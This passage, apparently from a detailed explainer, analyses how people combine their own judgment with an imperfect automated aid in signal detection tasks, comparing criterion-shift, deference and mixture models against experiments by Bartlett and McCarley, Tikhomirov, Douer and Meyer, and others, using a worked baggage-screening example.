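The optimum of 1.19 is lower than the 1.3 in the table of biases, probably because of the hierarchical fitting. *Hierarchical Models*, an online companion to a textbook by the statistician John Kruschke, explains that such models pull individual estimates towards the group. This would make the least sensitive participants look somewhat more sensitive, and the best shift in c is smaller for more sensitive people.

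Although the scores were tied, Bartlett and McCarley thought the sluggish Contingent Criterion model more plausible than deference. (One sentence of their discussion says that the evidence favours the "optimal" model, but the surrounding argument is clearly about the suboptimal one.) Their first reason was that the deference model fitted best when people's probabilities of deferring were spread evenly from 0 to 1, so that every rate from almost never to almost always was equally common. They thought it unlikely that people would have no common tendency.

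This argument depends on a technical choice. The model described the spread of deference probabilities with a beta distribution, which has a most common value ω and a concentration κ. Its two shape parameters are

ω(κ − 2) + 1 and (1 − ω)(κ − 2) + 1

When κ = 2, both shape parameters equal 1 whatever ω is, so the distribution is flat. The fitted value of ω, 0.50 (interval 0.01 to 0.96), is therefore not evidence for or against Coin Flip, as Bartlett and McCarley recognised.

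The prior, rather than the data, may have made κ settle at 2. In a Bayesian analysis, the prior is the probability assigned to each value before the data come in. Bartlett and McCarley gave κ a gamma prior with both parameters set to 0.001. This prior puts about 99% of its probability below 0.01, although researchers use such priors because they are supposed to be vague. For a similar model, Kruschke's (2014) program for *Doing Bayesian Data Analysis* applies the gamma prior to κ − 2, so that κ can't fall below 2. If Bartlett and McCarley did the same, their prior put about 99% of its probability on values of κ between 2 and 2.01, where deference rates are spread almost perfectly evenly.

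With 108 participants, the data would probably have outweighed even this prior if the rates had been tightly clustered, but might not have if they had been loosely clustered. So the analysis is some evidence against everyone deferring at about the same rate, but only weak evidence for the claim the argument depends on, that participants had no common tendency.

The second reason was that the shifts looked consistent. The intervals for the difference between fitted and optimal criteria excluded zero, and Bartlett and McCarley concluded that participants were "unanimously" too cautious about relying on the aid. But these intervals are for the average, which can be well below the optimum even when many individuals are above it.

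The bias data support a milder version of the claim. The distance between a person's two criteria averaged 1.3, with a standard deviation between participants of about 0.7 to 0.9, judging by the width of the intervals. Some of that variation was measurement noise. If the distances were roughly normal, about nine people in ten shifted their criteria in the right direction, but by less than the optimal 2.7. A spread of deference rates could produce a similar pattern.

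Their third reason was that small shifts fit with sluggish beta, the tendency of people to adjust their criterion too little. This argument has some force because people do this even without an aid, when they have nothing to defer to. The Contingent Criterion account needs to assume only that people respond to an aid's cue as they respond to other information about how likely a signal is.

The bias data also support a small argument that Bartlett and McCarley didn't make. If deference rates were spread evenly from 0 to 1, they would average 50%, as in Coin Flip, and the average bias would also be roughly the same as Coin Flip's, about −0.8 after a Yes and 0.9 after a No. Participants' values were −0.6 and 0.7. The fitted criteria of −0.54 and 0.60 are closer to these, and if the fits did use only overall totals, the model got that close without being fitted to the answers after each cue.

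The case for small shifts is reasonable but far from decisive. People who shift a criterion would overrule the aid mostly when their own impression is strong, whereas people who defer at random would overrule it equally often whatever their impression. Tikhomirov, Bartlett and colleagues (2023) later tested the inefficient strategies more directly in *Identifying inefficient strategies in automation-aided signal detection*.

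### Probability Matching as a rule of thumb

Bartlett and McCarley argue that people don't use Probability Matching, but they still recommend it to designers for rough predictions. An engineer deciding whether an aid is worth building wants to know how well people will do with it, and in these experiments the rule's predictions were off by only 0.11. The rule also requires only the operator's d′ and the aid's performance, with no information about how people will behave.

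The same distinction applies to DIC. Plummer (2006), in *Comment on article by Celeux et al*, describes the aim of DIC as finding an economical description of the data rather than the "true" model. Even if one of the fitted models had clearly beaten the others, that would mainly have shown that it was better at predicting more data of the same kind.

A rule that predicts the right number for the wrong reason can fail when conditions change. Suppose the screener in the running example had a d′ of 3, the same as the aid. Probability Matching would predict an aided d′ of 3, because averaging two equal sets of rates changes nothing. But if the screener made 48% of the optimal shift, their aided d′ would be about 3.6. An engineer who trusted the rule would conclude that the aid was useless to this screener, when it could raise their d′ by about 0.6.

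Bartlett and McCarley tested only one aid, with a d′ of 3, on one task, with equal numbers of orange and blue samples. They say the pattern needs checking with other tasks and levels of reliability. *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* varies the aid's reliability. *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance* uses a simulated baggage screening task, also with a 93%-reliable aid. People's performance in that task was closest to Coin Flip, so Probability Matching would have overestimated it.

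The participants were also an unusual group of operators. Their average age was about 22, 90 of the 113 recruits were women, and none had any experience of the job. A professional screener works with the same software for months and might learn to rely on it more, or less if most of its alarms are false. However, participants learned the right answer after every trial, which few professionals do. Whether the aid gives its answer before or after the image appears probably matters less. Bartlett and McCarley cite a luggage-screening study by Wiegmann and colleagues (2006) in which people depended on the aid about as much in either case.

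Finally, the simulated aid's mistakes were independent of the participants'. If a real aid and its operator tend to misjudge the same cases, Probability Matching still predicts an aided d′ of 2.91 for the screener. But for a screener with criteria of −0.6 and 0.6, a correlation of 0.5 between the aid's evidence and the screener's would lower the aided d′ from 2.89 to about 2.7.

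## Small shifts of criterion or occasional deference: telling the two apart

In the 2017 model fits, small criterion shifts and deference did almost equally well, and Bartlett and McCarley preferred small shifts mainly because they seemed more plausible. The two habits differ in which of the aid's answers the operator overrules, but we can't tell them apart by accuracy.

### Two bags that contradict the aid

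The two screeners from earlier both reach an aided d′ of 2.5. One shifts the criterion to −0.31 after a Yes from the aid and to 0.31 after a No. The other copies the aid on a random 58% of bags and judges the rest alone.

Suppose the aid clears two bags that both look suspicious. One shows a vague shadow, 0.2 standard deviations to the knife side of the midpoint, and the other shows something very like a blade, at 1.5. The shifting screener lets the shadow through, because 0.2 is below the shifted criterion of 0.31, and stops the blade. The deferring screener has a 42% chance of stopping each bag, which is the chance of not copying the aid on that trial.

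After the aid's No, the bag with the shadow has about a 10% chance of containing a knife and the bag with the blade-like shape has about a 59% chance, so the shifting screener makes the better choice both times. The deferring screener makes up for this on bags in between. For example, a bag whose image is at 0.8 has only a 26% chance of containing a knife after the aid's No. The shifting screener stops every such bag, while the deferring screener stops only 42%.

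The table is based on a batch of 1,000 bags, half of which contain knives, and covers all the bags for which the image and the aid suggest different answers. The boundary between moderate and strong evidence is 1.32, the point at which overruling the aid becomes the better choice.

| Strength of the image's evidence against the aid | Bags | Errors by the shifting screener | Errors by the deferring screener |
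|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (below 0.31) | 65 | 6 | 28 |
| Moderate (0.31 to 1.32) | 105 | 79 | 48 |
| Strong (above 1.32) | 35 | 10 | 19 |

Each screener makes about 95 errors on these bags. The shifting screener never overrules the aid on weak evidence and always does on moderate or strong evidence, while the deferring screener overrules it 42% of the time at every level of evidence.

### What the answers alone can reveal

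With X-ray images or coloured dots, an experimenter can't observe how strong the evidence seemed to the participant. But small criterion shifts and occasional deference also produce different patterns of answers, which the experimenter can detect by counting hits and false alarms separately for each cue.

Moving a criterion doesn't affect how well the screener tells bags apart, so the shifting screener still has a d′ of 2 among the bags that the aid flags. The deferring screener copies the aid on 58% of those bags and judges the other 42%. This gives a hit rate of 0.58 + 0.42 × 0.841, or 0.933, and a false alarm rate of 0.58 + 0.42 × 0.159, or 0.647, which together correspond to a d′ of 1.1. A drop in sensitivity after each cue is therefore a sign of deference, although a screener who looked less carefully when an aid was present would show one too.

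*Beyond AI advice* (2026) takes another approach and applies signal detection theory to the advice itself. Sensitivity is a person's ability to accept correct advice and reject incorrect advice, and bias is a general tendency to accept or reject advice whatever its quality. The model can therefore distinguish people who use too little advice from people who can't tell which advice to use.

This analysis clearly separates the two screeners when applied to the bags in the table. The shifting screener accepts 40% of the aid's correct answers and 10% of its incorrect ones, which gives a sensitivity to the quality of advice of about 1.0 and a strong tendency to reject advice. This screener takes too little advice but chooses it with some skill. The deferring screener takes more advice but accepts 58% of both correct and incorrect answers, so the sensitivity is zero.

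To use this method, an experimenter has to know what people would have answered without the aid. The experimenter can ask them before the aid responds, but people who have already committed to an answer may treat advice differently from people who see the advice first.

### Replacing pictures with numbers

Tikhomirov and colleagues tested the sluggish Contingent Criterion model in two experiments that used probabilistic numeric readings instead of pictures. Signals and noise each produced a range of values, and participants judged which of the two had produced each reading. This task suits the question well because the experimenter knows how strongly each reading favoured one answer or the other.

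Different groups of participants did an easier or a harder version of the task. In the published paper, the groups differed in the mean readings for signals and noise. According to the 2022 preprint by Tikhomirov and colleagues, they differed in the standard deviation instead. Either change alters sensitivity.

For someone choosing a cutoff on the scale of readings, though, the two changes have different effects. Suppose the means are 10 points apart and the standard deviation is 5, so that d′ is 2. With the usual 93%-reliable aid, the best cutoffs lie 6.6 points either side of the midpoint. Halving the distance between the means and doubling the standard deviation both reduce d′ to 1, but the first moves the best cutoffs out to 13.2 points and the second to 26.4. A person who always moved the cutoff by the same few points would therefore look much more sluggish when the standard deviation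 is doubled.

Making the task harder can help to tell shifting from deference. If the screener's own d′ fell from 2 to 1, a shifting screener would have to double the shift in c, from 0.31 to 0.62, to keep giving the aid the same fraction of its proper weight. A deferring screener who went on copying 58% of the aid's answers would show little change in measured bias, which after a Yes would go from −0.93 to −0.84. Neither model requires people to keep the same fraction or rate when a task gets harder, so these predictions apply only to people who do.

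Overall performance would again do little to distinguish the two screeners, because they would reach a d′ of about 2.0 and 1.9. Both would also fall further below the optimum than in the easier task. *Leaving money on the table* reports that people fell furthest from optimal in the most difficult task, and either habit could produce that result.

Tikhomirov and colleagues fitted three models to their data. The first was the Contingent Criterion model. The second, which they call Discrete Deference, generalizes Coin Flip and Probability Matching by making the probability of deferring to the aid a free parameter. The third was a mixture model, in which participants choose at random between the Contingent Criterion and Discrete Deference strategies on every trial.

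The mixture's predictions follow from the other two. Let w be the share of trials on which the operator uses a shifted criterion, and q the probability of copying the aid on the remaining trials. After a Yes from the aid,

HR = w × HR(shifted criterion) + (1 − w) × [q + (1 − q) × HR(unaided)]

and the false alarm rate has the same form. After a No, copying the aid never produces a Yes, so the lone q inside the brackets disappears.

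Suppose a third screener uses the shifting screener's method on a random half of the bags and the deferring screener's method on the rest. This screener also reaches an aided d′ of 2.5, because the two methods produce nearly the same hit rate and nearly the same false alarm rate. But unlike either of the others, this screener overrules the aid on 21% of the bags where the contrary evidence is weak and on 71% of those where it is moderate or strong.

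The mixture model fitted best, and Tikhomirov and colleagues concluded that operators are inefficient both because they adjust their criterion too little and because they sometimes hand the decision over to the aid.

### How much the mixture's success proves

The result counts equally against the view that small criterion shifts alone explain how people follow the aid and the view that deference alone does. If every participant had followed one of the simpler models, the mixture's additional parameters would have given it no advantage.

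However, the best-fitting mixture always fits the data at least as closely as either the Contingent Criterion model or Discrete Deference, because it becomes the first when w is 1 and the second when w is 0. A fair comparison has to penalise the mixture for its extra parameters, as DIC does.

How much the extra parameters matter depends on the data being fitted. Someone who does the task with and without an aid produces six basic proportions: a hit rate and a false alarm rate when working alone, after the aid's Yes and after its No. In its simplest form, Discrete Deference has three parameters (the person's d′, the unaided criterion and q). The Contingent Criterion model has four, and the mixture has six. With as many parameters as proportions, the mixture could reproduce a wide range of results however the participants were using the aid. Trial-by-trial readings constrain it much more, because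 it must then predict which readings lead people to overrule the aid.

A penalty for parameters also can't protect against a process that none of the three models includes, such as a criterion that varies from bag to bag. A screener might never defer, but have a criterion after a Yes that varies around an average of −0.82, with a standard deviation of 0.84. After a Yes, this screener has a hit rate of 0.92 and a false alarm rate of 0.45, the same as the screener who mixes the two strategies. The Contingent Criterion model with fixed criteria couldn't fit those rates while keeping d′ at the screener's unaided value of 2. The mixture could, and would win the comparison even though the screener had never copied the aid.

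Trials with overwhelming evidence would distinguish the two models. Suppose the aid flags a bag that looks three standard deviations to the harmless side of the midpoint. The mixing screener still stops it 29% of the time, by copying the aid, while the screener with the wobbling criterion stops it less than 1% of the time. Only one or two bags in 1,000 look this harmless in the running example, so an ordinary block of 100 trials would seldom include any. With numeric readings, an experimenter could add as many as necessary.

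In the mixture model, people also choose a strategy at random on every trial. But someone who shifted a criterion for the first half of the session, then got tired and began copying the aid, would produce much the same totals. So would a group in which some people always shifted and others often deferred, if the experimenter pooled their answers. It is therefore safer to conclude that people use both strategies than that they choose between them at random each time.

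### One source at a time

Response times provide another kind of evidence. The Contingent Criterion model requires the operator to use both the aid's cue and their own evidence on every trial, whereas under Discrete Deference either one is enough. In *Do people use all information when making decisions with an automated aid?*, Kneeland and Houpt (2021) investigated whether people use both sources or only one when they have to answer quickly. Their participants judged lengths with help from a reliable but imperfect aid.

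Kneeland and Houpt used Systems Factorial Technology, a set of methods for working out from response times whether people process two sources of information together or one after the other, and whether they stop after one. The experimenter makes each source easy to read on some trials and hard on others, which gives four combinations. For each combination, S(t) is the share of trials on which the participant has not yet answered at time t. The survivor interaction contrast is then

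SIC(t) = [S(both hard) − S(only aid hard)] − [S(only length hard) − S(both easy)]

The survivor interaction contrast measures whether a hard length slows people down more when the aid is also hard to read. It shouldn't if people use only one source on each trial. Suppose participants consult only the aid on 60% of trials and only the length on the other 40%. Half a second into a trial, 50% of the aid-only trials are still unanswered if the aid is hard and 30% if it is easy. For the length-only trials, 70% are unanswered if the length is hard and 40% if it is easy. The overall proportion of unanswered trials, S, is then 0.58 when both sources are hard, 0.46 when only one is hard, and 0.34 when both are easy. The contrast is (0.58 − 0.46) − (0.46 − 0.34), or zero. The differences also cancel at every other time, so the curve is flat. If people instead read both sources in turn before answering,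 the curve would dip below zero and then rise above it.

In every condition, Kneeland and Houpt found the pattern expected of people who use one source at a time and stop after the first. They tried to encourage participants to use both sources by offering performance incentives and by letting some of them experience the aid failing early in training, but neither changed the pattern.

Participants could have produced this result by ignoring either the aid or the lengths. But a logistic regression, which estimates how much each source contributes to people's answers, suggested that they were probably using both over the trials as a whole. Kneeland and Houpt therefore suggest that people alternate, relying on the aid on some trials and on their own eyes on others.

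That is very close to Discrete Deference and hard to reconcile with a criterion that shifts on every trial. The evidence for deference comes from the response times. The regression alone doesn't favour either model, since a shifting criterion would also make both sources matter.

But those times come from a task in which people were in a hurry and so had good reason to stop after one source. Bartlett and McCarley's participants could look at the dots for as long as they liked. They also saw the aid's answer a second before the dots, which was long enough to shift their criterion in advance. Response times measured from the appearance of the dots might therefore suggest that a participant used only one source, even if they combined the two perfectly.

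A flat curve also doesn't rule out an interaction between the sources, because a real interaction can be too small to detect, particularly if making a source harder to read slows people only slightly. Nor does it rule out the mixture model, because a participant who shifted a criterion on a small share of trials and used a single source on the rest would produce an almost flat curve.

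## What each model predicts as the aid becomes more reliable, and what people do

Most experiments comparing the models used a single aid, usually one that was correct on 93% of trials. At that reliability, several models predict similar aided sensitivities. The predictions differ more when the aid is poor, because some of the rules still give weight to advice that the operator would do better to ignore.

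### Predictions for three aids

The table gives the predicted aided d′ for the screener in the running example, whose own d′ is 2. The aids are unbiased and correct on 60%, 85% and 96% of bags. Half the bags contain a knife, and the screener's errors are independent of the aid's.

| Model | 60% aid | 85% aid | 96% aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal Weighting | 2.06 | 2.88 | 4.03 |
| Uniform Weighting | 1.77 | 2.88 | 3.89 |
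| Optimal Contingent Criterion | 2.04 | 2.64 | 3.66 |
| No/No | 1.54 | 2.55 | 3.36 |
| Best Decides | 2.00 | 2.07 | 3.50 |
| Probability Matching | 1.03 | 2.06 | 3.40 |
| Coin Flip | 1.17 | 2.04 | 2.57 |
| The aid alone | 0.51 | 2.07 | 3.50 |

The optimal Contingent Criterion model never predicts harm, because the screener can always leave the criterion where it was. With the 60% aid, the best criteria are −0.20 after a Yes and 0.20 after a No, but using them prevents only about five errors in 1,000 bags, an effect too small for any ordinary experiment to detect.

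Best Decides predicts a d′ of 2.00 until the aid's reliability passes 84%, the screener's own accuracy, and from there its prediction follows the aid's d′. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes a similar idea from psychology, the "confidence vs. trust hypothesis", which holds that operators rely on an alarm system when they trust it more than themselves and otherwise go by their own interpretation. The paper recommends working manually if you are more sensitive than the system. That is sensible for someone who would misuse a weak aid, but someone who would use it well would give up a lot of sensitivity. An 80%-reliable aid is less accurate than the screener, yet using it with the right criteria would raise the screener's d′ from 2.00 to 2.43.

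Coin Flip and Probability Matching predict harm from any aid less accurate than the screener. Probability Matching does worst with the 60% aid, because the screener defers to it in 60% of disagreements, compared with 50% under Coin Flip. No/No lowers the screener's d′ if the aid is less than about 73% reliable, and Uniform Weighting does so below about 66%.

*Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) cites Wickens and Dixon for a threshold of 70–75% reliability, below which people may do worse with automation than without it. None of the models implies a single threshold for everyone, and the optimal Contingent Criterion model has no threshold. Under Coin Flip, a 75%-reliable aid would harm our screener but help one with a d′ of 1, who is right only 69% of the time alone.

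### Why small shifts cost more with a better aid

None of the rules in the table describes an operator who shifts the criterion too little. The next table gives the number of errors in 1,000 bags for a screener who makes half the optimal shift, whatever the aid, and for one who always uses criteria of −0.6 and 0.6, about where participants in the 2017 experiments put theirs.

| What the screener does | 60% aid | 85% aid | 96% aid |
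|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the optimal shift | 154 | 93 | 34 |
| Makes half the optimal shift | 155 | 107 | 52 |
| Always uses −0.6 and 0.6 | 171 | 98 | 66 |
| Ignores the aid | 159 | 159 | 159 |
| Copies the aid | 400 | 150 | 40 |

A person who shifts their criterion only half as far as is optimal makes one extra error with the 60% reliable aid and 18 extra errors with the 96% reliable aid. The loss in d′ grows from 0.01 to 0.41.

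For example, a bag that looks like a typical harmless one, at −1 on the evidence scale, has a 17% chance of containing a knife if the 60% aid flags it and a 76% chance if the 96% aid does. A screener whose criterion is −0.6 lets the bag through in both cases, which is the right decision with the 60% aid but a bad one with the 96% aid.

The screener who makes half the optimal shift reaches more than 99% of the best attainable d′ with the 60% aid but only 89% with the 96% aid, even though the screener gives every aid the same fraction of the weight it deserves. A drop in efficiency as aids improve therefore doesn't show that people neglect good aids more than mediocre ones. They may neglect all aids equally, which lowers efficiency more when the aid is better.

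Fixed criteria give a different pattern, in which efficiency would be highest for the 85% aid. Criteria of −0.6 and 0.6 are three times as far apart as they should be for the 60% aid, fairly close to the best values for the 85% aid and much too close together for the 96% aid.

### Near the optimum with the worst aid

In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, which appeared online in 2020, Bartlett and McCarley tested aids with these three reliabilities, using the same dot-judging task as before. Only the 85% and 96% aids improved discrimination. The irony in the title is that people nevertheless came close to the best attainable performance with the 60% aid and fell far short of it with the 96% aid.

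Bartlett explains in the thesis version that people with the bad aid came close to optimal sensitivity only because the best thing to do with a nearly useless aid is to ignore it. Bartlett describes this as reliability going to zero, but an aid with two answers is useless at 50%, and one that was always wrong would be a perfect guide for anyone who reversed its answers. In the running example, a screener who ignored the aid would reach 98% of the best attainable d′ if the aid were 60% reliable, but only 55% if it were 96% reliable.

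Near-optimal performance with the 60% aid is therefore weak evidence of how much weight people gave it. A screener with criteria of −0.31 and 0.31, 1.5 times as far from zero as the best ones, would reach a d′ of 2.03, compared with 2.04 for using the aid perfectly and 2.00 for ignoring it.

The result does rule out heavy deference. Coin Flip and Probability Matching predict that a poor aid will cut the screener's d′ roughly in half, which is too large a drop to count as near-optimal. Even copying the 60% aid on a random tenth of trials would lower the screener's d′ to 1.81. If people sometimes defer, as Tikhomirov and colleagues' mixture model implies, they must defer to poor aids much less often than to good ones.

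Optimal Weighting and the optimal Contingent Criterion model fail with the 96% aid, because they predict optimal use of the aid and people weren't close to that. Best Decides also fails, because it predicts that people copy the 96% aid, which would give them 96% of the best d′ attainable from its Yes-or-No answers. Coin Flip is the only rule in the table that predicts a large shortfall with the 96% aid, but it fails with the 60% aid. So no fixed rule fits both aids. A model in which the criterion shifts in the right direction but not far enough does fit both, although it was unlikely to fail because it doesn't specify the size of the shift.

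The benefit from the 85% aid is weaker evidence about whether people follow Best Decides. The model predicts that this aid helps only people whose own d′ is below 2.07. The average d′ in the 2017 experiments was about 2, so a similar group would include many people below 2.07, and the group average would rise even if everyone followed Best Decides.

The 60% result and Meyer and Kuchar's conclusion that people give invalid aids too much weight may differ mostly in degree, although they seem to conflict. With a worthless aid, criteria of −0.31 and 0.31 would lower the screener's d′ to 1.91, and criteria of −0.6 and 0.6 would lower it to 1.69. The same mistakes do less harm with an aid that is right 60% of the time, because that aid provides some information.

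### How much influence people keep

People's criteria, unlike aided d′, can show whether they gave a better aid more weight. Douer and Meyer measured both, as well as how much the person influenced the final answer.

Sixty students at Tel Aviv University played quality inspectors. Each item appeared as a rectangle, and defective items tended to be taller than intact ones. For half of the students, the two ranges of heights overlapped so much that a perfect judge of height would have had a d′ of 1. For the other half, the ranges overlapped less, and that d′ would have been 2.3. A red or green square showed the aid's answer. Each student judged 100 items with an aid that was about 69% reliable (d′ = 1) and 100 with one that was about 87% reliable (d′ = 2.3).

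Only 40% of the items were defective, but accepting a defective item lost more points than rejecting an intact one. These effects cancelled out, so the best criterion without an aid was neutral.

Douer and Meyer call their third quantity responsibility, and here it means causal influence. It is the share of the uncertainty about the person's answer that remains once you know the aid's answer:

influence = H(answer | cue) / H(answer)

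H is Shannon's entropy, which for a Yes-or-No answer is 1 when both answers are equally likely and 0 when the answer is certain. A screener who always copies the aid has an influence of 0, because the aid's cue completely determines the screener's answer.

With the usual 93% aid, our screener would have an influence of 22% when using the optimal criteria and 45% when using −0.6 and 0.6. A screener who ignored the aid would score 73% rather than 100%, because the screener and the aid are responding to the same knives and usually agree anyway. The measure is therefore slightly awkward for comparing people of different ability, but it works well for comparing what a person did with what the same person should have done.

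| Inspector's d′ | Aid's d′ | Influence, best | Influence, actual | Aided d′, best | Aided d′, actual | Distance between criteria, best | Distance between criteria, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 69% | 77% | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 12% | 46% | 2.3 | 2.0 | 3.9 | 2.0 |
| 2.3 | 1 | 87% | 85% | 2.3 | 2.1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 47% | 60% | 3.0 | 2.6 | 1.7 | 1.1 |

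In three of the four combinations of inspector and aid, the weight given to each was fairly close to ideal. In the fourth, the less accurate inspectors used the accurate aid and should have given their own judgment almost no weight, but they gave it nearly half. They reached a d′ of 2.0 and would have reached 2.3 by copying the aid.

Best Decides gets this case wrong, since it predicts that these inspectors would copy the aid and have no influence. It is also wrong about the accurate inspectors with the weak aid. It predicts that they would ignore the aid, with no distance between their criteria, but the distance was 0.7, exactly the optimal distance under the Contingent Criterion model.

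The results from the same accurate inspectors count against models in which people defer to the aid at random. With the weak aid, Probability Matching predicts an aided d′ of 1.3 for these inspectors and Coin Flip predicts 1.6, but their actual d′ was 2.1. For the less accurate inspectors with the accurate aid, Probability Matching predicts the correct d′ of 2.1, but it predicts criteria 3.1 apart when they were actually 2.0 apart. It also predicted aided d′ well and bias badly in the 2017 experiments.

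### Following more, but not enough more

Both groups of inspectors in this experiment responded to the quality of the aid, but only about 35–40% as much as they should have. When the less accurate inspectors moved from the weak aid to the accurate one, the distance between their criteria grew from 1.2 to 2.0, but it should have grown from 1.6 to 3.9. For the accurate inspectors, it grew from 0.7 to 1.1 and should have reached 1.7.

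People shifted their criteria further for the better aid, but by less than its improvement called for. The less accurate inspectors made about 75% of the optimal shift with the weak aid and 51% with the accurate one, while the more accurate inspectors went from about 100% to 65%. So people neither gave every aid the same fraction of its proper weight nor kept the same two criteria for both aids.

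Across six conditions in two experiments, Douer and Meyer report a correlation of 0.98 between theoretical influence and average measured influence, and they take this as support for using the theory to predict behaviour. The correlation shows that influence rises and falls when it should, but it would be just as high if people kept far too much influence in the conditions where they should have kept little. This is roughly what happened, since measured influence was 46% and 43% in the conditions with a theoretical value of 12%.

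The shortfalls in aided d′ need some care. The experiment had no trials without an aid, so the inspectors' own sensitivities of 1 and 2.3 are what the rectangles allowed, and people who misjudge heights will do worse than that. If we put the inspectors' actual criteria into the Contingent Criterion equations and assume perfect eyesight, the aided d′ values should have been about 1.3, 2.1, 2.4 and 2.9, in the order of the table. The real values were lower in every case. The accurate inspectors with the weak aid are the clearest example, because their criteria were the right distance apart and they still fell short. (The exact optimum for them is 2.4, slightly above the figure in the table.)

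The small shift explains most of the loss, about 0.2 out of 0.3, only for the less accurate inspectors with the accurate aid. In the other three cases, most of the loss probably came from judging the rectangles badly. Douer and Meyer conclude from the d′ values that people combined the two sources poorly in all four cases, but that conclusion seems too strong.

They also say that the less accurate inspectors overestimated their own ability. That may well be right, but we can't infer it from the criteria, because someone who knew exactly how good the aid was but disliked giving up control would set the same criteria.

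### A reliable answer from an unreliable aid

Douer and Meyer ran a second experiment with 30 students, who all worked with the heavily overlapping rectangles. One of the aids was the accurate, neutral one from the first experiment, and the results were almost identical. Its influence was 43%, the aided d′ was 2.0 and the criteria were 2.0 apart.

The other aid was just as sensitive, with a d′ of 2.3, but was strongly biased towards "defective". It caught 99.6% of defective items and wrongly flagged 65% of intact ones. Overall, it was right only about 61% of the time, much like Bartlett and McCarley's worst aid. A red square was right 51% of the time, but a green square was right 99% of the time.

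The inspectors handled the red squares well, with a criterion of −0.4 as the best value and −0.1 as the one they used. After a green square, they used a criterion of 0.6. The best was 4.6, which means accepting the item almost regardless of how it looks. In 1,000 items, this aid would show a green square for about 212, of which 210 are intact. With a criterion of 0.6, an inspector would wrongly reject about 28 of those 210. Aided d′ was 1.0, compared with a possible 1.4.

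These inspectors were sceptical even of the one answer from the 61%-reliable aid that they had strong reason to believe. Their scepticism could look appropriate overall, because their influence was 85%, not far from the ideal 73%, and most of the squares they saw were red. The predictions in the table of models assume unbiased aids, so they can't be applied to a biased aid with the same overall reliability.

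### Harder tasks

The less accurate inspectors were in effect doing a harder version of the same task. *Leaving money on the table* reports an experiment on how task difficulty and the aid's reliability affect people's use of an aid, with data from 2023. The 127 participants did a signal detection task with and without an aid, and both the difficulty and the aid varied between participants. The researchers predicted in advance that people would use the aid less efficiently when it was more reliable or when the task was harder.

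Both predictions held. People fell short of the optimum throughout, and the gap was largest with the most reliable aid and with the hardest task. The loss of accuracy was "substantial".

The supplement, *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, uses the optimal Contingent Criterion model to predict a benchmark from each participant's unaided d′. A harder task lowers this benchmark too, so the result doesn't just reflect people doing worse at harder tasks.

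To see what might produce it, compare our screener with one whose own d′ is 1. Both use the 96% aid.

| | Screener with d′ = 2 | Screener with d′ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Best criteria | −1.59 and 1.59 | −3.18 and 3.18 |
| Aided d′ with the best criteria | 3.66 | 3.50 |
| Aided d′ with half the optimal shift | 3.26 | 3.25 |
| Aided d′ with criteria of −0.6 and 0.6 | 3.01 | 2.06 |

A screener with a d′ of 1 should follow this aid almost every time. If both screeners make half the optimal shift, the less sensitive one loses less accuracy relative to the optimum. But if both move the criterion the same distance on the evidence scale, the less sensitive one loses far more. With criteria of −0.6 and 0.6, the more sensitive screener makes about 33 extra errors per 1,000 bags and the less sensitive one makes about 112.

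The effect of difficulty is in one way more informative than the effect of reliability. Someone who gave every aid half of its proper weight would become less efficient as the aid improved but, with an excellent aid, would not become less efficient as the task got harder. With an 85% aid there would be a small decline, of 0.21 in d′ for the less sensitive screener against 0.16 for the other. A clear drop in efficiency as the task gets harder suggests that people fail to rely more on the aid when their own evidence gets worse, which is what the researchers concluded.

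Douer and Meyer's less accurate inspectors followed the accurate aid more than the accurate inspectors did, but gave it less weight. With that aid, the less accurate inspectors set their criteria 2.0 apart, compared with 1.1 for the accurate inspectors. Multiplying these distances by d′ gives the log odds that each group in effect assigned to the aid's answers, which were 2.0 for the less accurate group and about 2.5 for the accurate one. The right value was 3.9 for both groups, since it depends only on the aid.

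Other studies find that people follow aids more when they think a task is hard. In visual search experiments by Schwark and others, cited by Zhang and colleagues, participants used an aid more when the instructions called the task difficult, whether or not it was. Zhang and colleagues also cite Rieger and Manzey, who found that an aid offset some of the harm from time pressure, but people with the aid still did worse than the aid alone.

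### Does the aid make people faster?

Zhang and colleagues' own experiments seem at first to contradict this, because they found that aids helped in difficult tasks. Students in Taiwan decided as quickly as they could whether a shape was closer to a circle or an ellipse. The difficult task used shapes near the boundary between the two. An avatar above the shape suggested an answer, with different avatars for an 82%-reliable aid and a 50%-reliable one. Each student did 400 trials with each aid and 400 alone.

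By efficiency they mean speed of processing. If F(t) is the share of responses that a person has made by time t, their capacity coefficient is

C(t) = ln F(t) without the aid / ln F(t) with the aid

Suppose that after 600 milliseconds a person has answered 50% of trials without the aid and 60% with it. The coefficient is then −0.69/−0.51, or about 1.4, and a value above 1 means that the aid speeds people up. When the aid's suggestion was correct, the coefficient was generally about 1, so even good advice didn't make people faster. The 50% aid made them slower than having no aid, an effect that aided d′ doesn't measure. The students could have learned from the feedback after every trial that this aid carried no information, but they apparently still spent time on it.

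People can benefit more from an aid in hard tasks and still use it less efficiently, in the sense used for the models. With the 96% aid and criteria of −0.6 and 0.6, the screener with a d′ of 1 would go from 309 errors in 1,000 bags to 152, and the screener with a d′ of 2 from 159 to 66. The less sensitive screener would therefore avoid 157 errors, compared with 93 for the other, despite using the aid less efficiently.

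Zhang and colleagues excluded four of the 36 students from their analysis because, on difficult shapes, these students were right less than half the time when the 82% aid was wrong. The researchers took this as a sign that the students were not engaging with the task. But anyone who had decided to copy the 82% aid on difficult shapes would have failed the same check, and copying may have been the best policy for a student who found those shapes very difficult. The analysis of the remaining 32 students therefore leaves out the heaviest followers.

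In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues randomly mixed aids of different reliability instead of giving each its own session. Performance then depended less on the aid's reliability and more on whether the particular suggestion was correct. Their explanation is that people find it hard to learn how reliable an aid is when the aid keeps changing.

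## Whether people know how reliable the aid is

The models assume that the screener knows the aid is right 93% of the time. A screener who thinks it is right only 75% of the time will follow it too weakly, even if they set their criteria perfectly for a 75% reliable aid. Another screener may know the true figure and still shift their criterion too little. Better information about the aid's reliability would help only the first screener.

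### One pair of criteria, two possible causes

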